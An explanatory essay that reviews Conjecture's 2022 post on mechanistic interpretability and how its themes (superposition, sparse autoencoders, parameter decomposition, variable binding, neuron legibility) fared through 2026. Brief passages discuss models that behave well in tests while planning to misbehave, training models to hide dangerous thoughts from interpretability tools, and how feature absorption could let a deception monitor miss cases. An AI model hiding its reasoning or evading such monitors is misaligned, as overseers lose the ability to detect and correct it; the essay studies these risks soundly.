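# "Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research" (Conjecture, 2022): what it mapped and how it has held up

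## What is the post, and how has it been used?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs, step by step and in terms a person can follow. On 16 November 2022, Lee Sharkey, Sid Black and Beren Millidge of the London AI company Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a summary of current discussions among researchers in the field. It covers the problems they thought central, the methods they trusted, the field's growth and the reasons for doing the work. The post records what a small community expected two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI began to draw widespread public attention.

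### The basic ideas

A neural network is made of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a single number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer form an activation vector. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting millions or billions of them until the outputs are good. The people who run this procedure get a working system that they cannot explain.

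A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, though researchers still disagree on an exact definition. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, in a network that sorts photographs, one neuron might respond to wheels and another to car windows. A neuron in the next layer adds their two activations, subtracts 4 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If a photograph of a car gives 2 for wheels and 3 for windows, the later neuron outputs 1. If a photograph of a bicycle gives 2 and 0, it outputs zero. Wheels, windows and cars are features in this network, and the three neurons and the weights between them are a circuit.

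Real networks do contain circuits of this kind. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a car detector much like the one in the example in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They also found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If the last neuron in the example were polysemantic, an activation of 1 would no longer mean "car", and every explanation of a later circuit that assumed it did would be unreliable. The favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons in 2022 was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activation vectors.

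In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening up the "black box". The programme works from the bottom up. Anthropic's researchers explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers, that they start with features, parameters and circuits, without a prior theory, because they learned from hard experience how easy it is to be misled when studying neural networks.

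### Who took part, and what the authors disclaimed

The post's material came from conversations between researchers at Conjecture, the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Redwood Research (a non-profit AI safety laboratory in California), along with some independent researchers. Those were the five organisations Conjecture could name that had people working on the subject. Olah and Tristan Hume of Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, William Saunders of OpenAI and Neel Nanda, then independent, commented on or contributed to the text, as did others who stayed anonymous.

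These were well-informed people, and Olah had done as much as anyone to start the field. But Sharkey, Black and Millidge did not record how many researchers they had talked to, how they chose them or who held which view, so readers can't check their claims about what "most" researchers expect.

"Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research" presents the discussions it summarizes as Conjecture's own team understood them, and warns that it may misstate the views even of people who helped with it. It is not intended as a review of past work or a research agenda. Conjecture's perspective shows in places. Two months earlier, Black, Sharkey and colleagues had argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that directions in activation space cannot fully describe what a network represents. The post lists the same doubt first among the obstacles that would remain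 after superposition is solved.

The post also advertises nine or more jobs at Conjecture. The invitation to apply is in the last paragraph, just after a conclusion that calls this "a very exciting time" for the field. A company that is hiring has a reason to make its field sound promising, so the conclusion deserves somewhat less weight. More of the body text is about obstacles than about successes.

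### Four groups of themes

Nearly half of the post covers research topics, starting with superposition. Undoing superposition might let researchers list every feature of a model and check that none is dangerous, a hope known as "enumerative safety". The post then describes problems that would remain even if superposition were solved. Networks might store information in forms other than directions, including forms nobody yet knows how to recognise. They might also be too messy inside for any tidy set of human concepts to fit.

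The post also discusses when circuits appear during training. The known case was the induction head, a circuit that lets a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. For example, if "Sid Black" has appeared once in a text, the model predicts "Black" after the next "Sid". Researchers at Anthropic had found that learning induction heads caused a visible drop in a model's error, and Olah suggested that a smooth learning curve might be made of many such drops, each too small to see. The post then turns to puzzles about learning in general, such as grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. The last research topic is automation, the use of AI models to label neurons, propose experiments and eventually choose what to change in the model under study.

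The themes on research practices and tools address the worry that researchers will fool themselves. One remedy is to test interpretability methods where the right answer is available. A researcher can train a tiny network on a single task, or skip training and compile a known program into network weights, then check whether a method recovers the program. Another remedy comes from biology, where many laboratories study the same fruit fly and build on each other's results. The post called for a few transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to be shared in the same way, with open weights, several copies trained from different random starting points, and versions saved throughout training. It also called for causal evidence, so that anyone who claims neuron X drives neuron Y should change X and see what happens to Y. Because such experiments are easy to run on a computer, the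 post argued that the field "can and should have much higher standards of evidence" than biology.

The authors raised more questions about field building than they answered. Most of the work happened outside universities, and newcomers lacked software for looking inside models, though Nanda had begun to address this with a library called EasyTransformer. The authors suggested that organisations hire more independent researchers. They thought that if powerful AI was close, the field did not have time to wait for people to advance through academic careers. They also thought computational neuroscientists already had much of the relevant training.

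The final group concerned theories of impact, which are accounts of how a line of research would make AI safer. The post pointed to lists of such accounts by Nanda and by Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, and added that some routes to impact become available only once the science has reached a certain level. It then described how success, or the appearance of it, could do harm. Better theory might speed up AI capabilities as much as safety, and engineers might use interpretability to find and fix the weak points of more powerful models. Armies that avoided neural networks as untrustworthy might start to use them. Companies might also use inadequate interpretability to oversell the safety of dangerous models, which the post called "safety washing".

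### Which statements can events confirm?

Only part of this is prediction. The post mixes four kinds of statement, and each calls for a different sort of check.

| Kind of statement | Example from the post | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | "we might very soon be able to automate some components of interpretability research" | Whether it happened, once "very soon" and "some components" have a definite meaning |
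| Open question | "What should be the Drosophila and mouse of mechanistic interpretability?" | Whether researchers found an answer, or went on finding the question useful |
| Recommendation | "ground our interpretability methods firmly in the theory of causality" | Results from people who followed the advice, against results from people who did not |
| Warning | "simply training our networks to be good at hiding dangerous thoughts" | What happens when somebody takes the step in question |

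The post's expectations are hard to score because almost none has a date or a threshold. The only future date in the text is the deadline for job applications, 2 December 2022. Elsewhere the post uses "might", "probably" and "short- to medium-term future". It says that a solution to superposition would be unlikely to solve interpretability as a whole, which can be proved wrong only if somebody first solves superposition. The remark on automation is easier to check because the post names neuron labelling as a task that machines might soon take over, and readers can see whether a working labelling system appears within a few years. The warning about hidden thoughts applies if a developer rewards a model during training for looking safe to an interpretability tool that can't yet withstand that pressure, so it stays untested until somebody does this.

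In a comment on LessWrong, a web forum where the post also appeared, Robert Kirk (a PhD student at University College London, according to his profile) pointed out that "automating" was also ambiguous. It could mean having machines interpret a given network or having them invent better methods of interpretation. He thought most of the passage fit the first meaning, though its closing sentence leaned towards the second. He considered the first kind of automation more tractable and probably necessary for large models, but thought safety might not require the second. The distinction matters for any verdict on the passage, because one kind of automation could arrive years before the other.

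Kirk had two smaller corrections. He said that the work the post called deep learning theory was really a science of robust observations that nobody had yet explained mathematically. He also thought the post took too narrow a view of "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that exist at the start of training and can learn a task almost as well as the full network. The post discussed only whether dangerous circuits could be removed at that stage, but Kirk pointed out that such subnetworks, being sparser, might also be easier to interpret.

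### An objection to the whole enterprise

Peter S. Park, who later co-wrote a survey of deception by AI systems, raised a more basic doubt in the comments, that mechanistic interpretability "may not be a reliable safety plan for AGI-scale models" (systems of roughly human ability or beyond). Park makes the argument in the essay *The limited upside of interpretability*. It rests on computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Park thinks that a capable AI agent and its environment probably form such a system. If so, the efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour is to run it in an exact copy of its environment, and studying its internals will do no better.

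In discussion, Park applied this to the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that behaves well in tests but plans to misbehave later. Researchers can confirm any pattern they find in its internals only in the environments they have tried, and the dangerous environment is by assumption new. Park compared the problem with genetics. Biologists still cannot read from the genome that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a drive to maximise their descendants. They know it almost entirely from behaviour, such as what happened once birth control became available.

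Millidge, who had worked in neuroscience, replied under Park's essay that the field studies a comparably complex object and keeps making progress. Millidge added that interpretability tools might allow targeted changes to a model without a full understanding of it, and that researchers can apply the tools to the weights before running the system. Park partly conceded, writing that the yield of useful knowledge from interpretability would be "slow, not zero". The two agreed that neuroscience advances at a respectable pace, but one that is probably too slow if powerful AI arrives soon.

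That exchange rightly moved the dispute from principle to speed. Irreducibility rules out exact prediction, but Park accepts that coarse models of a complex system can make sound general predictions. The argument therefore depends on whether an intention to deceive is a coarse or fine-grained property of a network, and Park supports the claim that it is fine-grained with only an analogy and a guess. The objection is still a good argument against relying on interpretability alone. Many in the field later lowered their hopes too, though for more practical reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay overview from 2026, researchers gave up on finding one master technique after attempts at useful work, such as lie detection, mostly did no better than simpler methods.

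### Later use, and the 2025 review

The clearest trace of the post in later literature is a citation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a long review for researchers and practitioners that lists "Sharkey et al., 2022a" among the accessible introductions to the field. This is very probably the Conjecture post, because Sharkey's other first-author report that year is a technical piece on sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate superposed features, and would be an odd choice for beginners. The citation points newcomers to a readable overview and does not support any finding.

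Sharkey returned to the subject just over two years later, by then at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reviews the current frontier and advises on which problems to put first, which the 2022 post expressly did not attempt. Nanda and Saunders, who had helped with the post, co-wrote the paper, as did researchers from Harvard, MIT, King's College London and Imperial College London, a sign that the field was no longer almost wholly outside universities.

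The review keeps much of the 2022 material. It still lists as open problems how to break a network into parts that people can understand, how to check that an explanation is true, and how to automate the work. The theories of impact have grown into a full part on applications, which covers monitoring AI systems, controlling them and predicting what they will do. A part on "socio-technical" problems is largely new and covers, among other things, how interpretability could serve regulation and governance. The advice on recruiting and training is mostly gone, as one would expect once a field has less trouble attracting people. Double descent and lottery tickets, which had their own entries among the 2022 theory questions, no longer have headings.

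This continuity is not good evidence that the post influenced later work on its themes, because research on superposition and causality had begun before it was published. Anthropic's paper on superposition came out earlier, and the post took its list of possible solutions from that paper. The post also cites causal experiments by Redwood Research. Academic work on causality in neural networks went back further still. A commenter under *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper's critique of the field, pointed to a series of papers by Geiger, Icard, Potts and others that began in 2020, and complained that safety researchers were neglecting this work.

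Later work also resembles the post for a simpler reason. Sharkey, Black and Millidge had asked people what they were working on and what they planned to do next, and several of those people then did it. Olah's team at Anthropic, for example, would probably have pursued its plans without the post. Showing influence would take other evidence, such as a statement in a paper that the post prompted its choice of problem, or a researcher's recollection of entering the field because of it.

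## Has superposition been solved?

Nobody has solved superposition by the standard of the 2022 post, which described a solution as "the ability to enumerate all the features that a network represents". Enumerative safety depends on a complete list of features, which might also let researchers check that no feature of a certain kind takes part in a dangerous circuit. No such list exists for any large language model. Researchers have since tried a version of each of the post's three strategies. Much of the field's effort went into one of them, the sparse autoencoder, before its results proved disappointing.

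### Five features in two dimensions

The post took its account of the problem from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who in *Toy Models of Superposition* studied a network small enough to work through by hand. It compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature in the compressed space. Wᵀ maps the compressed vector back to the features, the bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, giving more weight to errors on important features.

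Suppose there are five features but only two numbers in h. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with neighbours 72° apart, so that the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The entry of WᵀW for any two features is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.309 at 72° and −0.809 at 144°. Set every bias to −0.309, which exactly cancels the spillover from one active neighbour. With the corners numbered in order, the outputs are:

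| Active features (each with value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, a little below the correct value of 1, and the other four outputs are correctly zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active, they happen to reinforce each other, and both outputs are exactly 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they cancel. Each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output misses both. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each side, so after the bias its output is 0.309 even though it is absent.

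The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues found in training that when the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Many features of language are active much less than 10% of the time, since few words in any text refer to a particular person or place.

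Superposition makes networks much harder to interpret. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first number in h changes whenever any of the five features is active, so that number alone reveals very little. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. They thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

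### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the work since 2022 has looked for the overlapping directions in trained models, without changing the models. The post calls such a set of directions a sparse overcomplete basis. It is overcomplete because it has more directions than the layer has neurons, and sparse because each activation vector needs only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues liked that this approach could not harm the model's performance. But they warned that nobody would know how many features to look for, and that a large model might need at least a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

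A month after the post, three Conjecture researchers proposed a simple way to find them. Sharkey, Millidge and Braun, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), trained a network with a single hidden layer to copy its input. For an activation vector a, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

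The columns of W_d are the directions in the dictionary, and the vector f has one entry, called a latent, for each direction. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy. The second, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The pentagon shows why the penalty favours the true directions. An SAE can rebuild feature 1 from its own direction with a coefficient of 1, at a penalty of λ. Building the same vector from the two neighbouring directions takes a coefficient of 1.618 on each, at a penalty of 3.236λ. But the penalty also makes the correct coefficient too small, because the loss for feature 1 is lowest at a coefficient of 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage and designed later SAEs to correct it.

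The December 2022 method recovered the known features from simulated data but struggled on real models, according to *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a replication by other researchers. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic also replicated it. Ten months later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted interpretable features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the paper puts the number of features at more than 4,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-wrote, concluded that "a scalable, unsupervised method" could resolve superposition. The method did scale, as in 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16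 million latents on one layer of GPT-4.

Larger dictionaries did not bring researchers closer to a complete list of features, however. As a dictionary grows, its broad latents break up into narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematical text might be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. The interpretability company Goodfire observes in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* that bigger SAEs on the same model keep producing finer features and do not converge on a true set. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that, in the extreme, a dictionary of this general kind could give every training example its own entry. The length of the list depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, so it cannot show how many features the model has.

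Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "snake". Training penalizes activating both on "snake" more than activating just one, so the snake latent comes to encode the first letter too, and the S latent stops activating on that word. The S latent still looks like an S detector in nearly every example a researcher would check. If the general latent represented deception instead, a monitor based on it would miss any cases that a narrower latent had absorbed.

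SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unexplained, and checking every latent would not cover that part. According to a figure cited by Bushnaq and colleagues, when OpenAI's researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model did only as well as GPT-4 had done after 10% of its training compute.

### A practical test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs are useful despite being incomplete. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight and sum the model's activations. They compared it with probes that could use only one SAE latent, or a few. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets,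 including jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do better, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Probes with a single latent could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also scored about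 0.04 to 0.05 lower on these prompts than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

Results from one task are not conclusive, and Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar results across a wide variety of datasets, which makes an unlucky choice of task a less likely explanation. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. DeepMind's team made further SAE research a lower priority as part of a wider change of strategy.

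The best remaining case for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for, because they don't need labelled examples of a target as linear probes do. In the DeepMind study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so the team corrected the data before the comparison, and this correction helped the linear probe win. Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws of this sort with simpler methods, which weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't refute it. Finding some unexpected things is useful, but it is much easier than finding all of them, which the guarantee sought in the post would require.

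### Building models with less superposition

Elhage and colleagues thought that researchers could probably train models without superposition, but that these models would perform much worse. OpenAI's experience fits that forecast well. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

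The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers which type it is. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then carries the type to the end of the string.

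The best-known language-model circuit of 2022 was much coarser. Redwood Research had studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "After Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a key to" with "Anna", a task called indirect object identification. That circuit consists of 26 attention heads, each with nearly 200,000 weights. Gao and colleagues can account for individual weights, which lets them predict mistakes. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute it. The sparse model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models make sense individually, which is not true of an ordinary model.

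OpenAI had to train these models from scratch, so their circuits do not explain the models people use. The new models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. Even the small models retain some superposition, especially on harder tasks.

Hybrid approaches, which change a model just enough to make its features easier to find afterwards, have received the least attention. Anthropic had already tried something similar with SoLU, an alternative to ReLU that appeared to make neurons easier to interpret, but Conjecture noted that most networks in production did not use it. The nearest later attempt is a second experiment by Gao and colleagues. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each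 layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This approach differs slightly from the 2022 proposal because it leaves the ordinary model unchanged. Two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model are also weak evidence that the translation captures everything that matters.

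### From activations to weights

By 2025 Sharkey, who had helped start the work on SAEs, thought it was in crisis. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) borrows Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers share a framework until unexplained results accumulate and force them to look for another. Polysemantic neurons had brought on one such crisis, which superposition and SAEs resolved. But nobody could define a feature satisfactorily, some features seemed to occupy several dimensions instead of one direction, and the new framework did not explain why features form particular shapes in activation space. In Sharkey's view the DeepMind results finally brought on the new crisis, though good work with the existing methods continued. By 2026 there was also a claim that most neurons are legible after all. Sharkey had a stake in this argument, because the essay proposes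 an alternative that Sharkey's own team was developing.

That alternative, parameter decomposition, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece responds to a single direction in its input, v_c, and writes to a single direction in its output, u_c. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. For example, switching off a piece that stores the fact that the sky is blue should make no difference when the network is adding two numbers. Goodfire, where Sharkey now works, tried an early version of the method on a network with five features in two dimensions, like the one above. The method started with 20 pieces. Five came to match the five feature directions, and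 the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

Bushnaq, Sharkey and colleagues applied a stricter version in 2026 to a language model with 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is on each input. The training procedure then switches the unimportant pieces partly or wholly off, in combinations chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalises that change. This discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one copy as important at a time, some combinations would leave the other copies on, and the output would be too large.

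The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. When the team varied the number of available pieces eightfold in a separate test, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This difference is the best evidence so far that a method can produce a list of pieces whose length depends on the model rather than on the number available. The team also traced computations spread over several attention heads and manually edited the part of the model that predicts emotions.

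The decomposition is still far from accurate enough for a safety guarantee. With only the important pieces switched on, the model did about as well as the original had done after 8 to 12% of its training. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions had moved, rose from 0.83 to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to a search of that length, though they note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

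In a forum post about the paper, the team nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, another group (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger, and used it to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit. Their method ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, so it may inherit some of the problems Sharkey hoped to avoid. Recovering parts of an already known circuit is also much easier than listing everything a model does.

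## Did the other research themes prove right?

Researchers have since found examples of most of the obstacles beyond superposition that the 2022 post listed, usually in a milder form than it warned of. Automation arrived first. The argument about messiness reopened in October 2026 and continues.

### Features that are not directions

One worry was that two features might share a direction in activation space and differ only in magnitude. A researcher who looked only at directions could then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

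Csordás, Potts and colleagues found this kind of code in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The team trained such networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and the smallest ones marked each symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the summary.

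A simplified case shows why this would defeat the usual tools. Let the symbol a be the vector (1, 0) and b the vector (0, 1). The summary of a two-symbol sequence is the first symbol plus one tenth of the second:

| Sequence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0.1 |
| ba | 0.1 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1.1 |

The four points lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. The first symbol is easy to read, since the first number is above 0.5 only if that symbol is a. But the second symbol alternates along the line (a, b, a, b), so no single cut separates the sequences that end in a from those that end in b. A linear probe for the second symbol would fail, even though the points encode that symbol. The network can recover it by identifying the first symbol, subtracting that symbol's contribution and magnifying the remainder.

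Larger networks trained on the same task used ordinary directions, so this code may be a workaround for networks with limited space. Transformers also rescale each activation vector to a standard length before it enters a layer, which removes the overall length but preserves the proportions between the numbers. Those proportions carry most of the information in the example, so a similar code remains possible in a large language model.

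*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes a better-known exception to the linear picture: language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in two dimensions, and the months likewise. A model can work out "two days after Monday" by moving round the circle. When the researchers changed a day's position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers changed to match.

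Only the recurrent networks fit the post's description. Points on a circle have the same magnitude and different directions, the reverse of what the post described. A method that looks for directions can find all seven weekdays, because each has its own direction, but it would miss the cycle they form, which the model uses to calculate.

### Keeping track of who lives where

The post's example of a more exotic representation was variable binding. A model that reads "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" must store who lives where as well as which people and countries appear, because swapping the countries gives a different sentence with the same four names. Vector symbolic architectures, which are schemes for representing structured information as vectors, store these pairings by combining the vector for a role with the vector for whatever fills it.

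Feng and Steinhardt found a simple solution in real language models, which they described in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). The model adds a tag to each item, and the tags come in matching pairs:

Alice: f(Alice) + s₁  France: g(France) + t₁

Bob: f(Bob) + s₂  Thailand: g(Thailand) + t₂

Here f and g stand for the model's usual representations of a person and a country. When asked where Alice lives, the model selects the country whose tag, t₁, is paired with Alice's tag, s₁. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by adding s₂ − s₁ to Alice's activations and s₁ − s₂ to Bob's. The model then answered that Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France.

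In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger studied nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models compensate by also looking up an item through its partner and by following a direct pointer to it. A formula combining all three methods agreed 95% with the models' next-word predictions.

The post was therefore right that binding was worth studying, but the method models use is less exotic than the post warned it might be. The tags are ordinary directions that a researcher can find and edit. They still pose a problem for enumerative safety, because a tag such as s₁ has no meaning outside the text in which it occurs. Even a complete list of features would not show who lives where without an account of how the model matches the tags.

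### How messy are networks inside?

In 2022 some researchers expected to find clearly identifiable features and circuits in neural networks. Others expected vast numbers of overlapping correlations that no set of human concepts could capture. Conjecture reported that most people in the field placed large transformers somewhere between these extremes. Anyone who expects the second has little reason to look for individual circuits and might instead model a network's behaviour at a coarser level.

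Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that neural networks are largely tidy. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view by co-writing, with Chris Olah, the work that made the car-and-cat neuron famous. On the usual reading, that neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it", as AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* puts it.

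Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Gao Yunyi's *Overturning Everything!* (2026), published in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes the evidence. In the original studies, researchers generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The network's training data included many animals, so the generated images were full of whiskers and fur, and people concluded that the neuron responded to animals. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the network more like real photographs do, and also looked at what made the neuron's activation most negative. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat raised the activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

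A commenter on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* had already imagined how such a mistake could arise. Suppose a neuron tracks entropy, and an observer who has never heard of entropy sees it respond both when a system warms up and when two gases mix. The observer will conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions.

The essay's second case is a circuit that Olah and Cammarata had presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. According to Gao Yunyi, experiments that cut connections one by one showed that these neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera and pass this information to both the car and the dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition would require.

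Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new features from its existing ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret originally, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says these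 numbers depend on how much counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, so they cannot settle the matter by themselves.

Cammarata tested superposition directly by retraining InceptionV1 with one early layer reduced from 480 neurons to 10, to see whether the lack of space would force unrelated features to share neurons. According to Gao Yunyi, all ten neurons were interpretable, and each responded to a broader range of related features. For example, one neuron replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because in the toy models of superposition, only features that were rarely active overlapped. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory does not clearly predict that unrelated features would share neurons in that layer. A test on rare features, such as the names of individual people, would be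 fairer.

Several researchers rejected the essay's broader conclusion in comments to MIT Technology Review (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the study of recurrent networks above, thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

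Hilton's figure can't be a measurement, because there is no agreed unit for how much of a model someone understands. But it is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what every part of a machine is for and still be unable to explain how the machine works. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* examines the assumption that a large enough list of features would completely describe the model. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

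### Measurements after the essay

Potts's complaint about a hunch applies less to the work that followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each word. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks at each step, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped these connections into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

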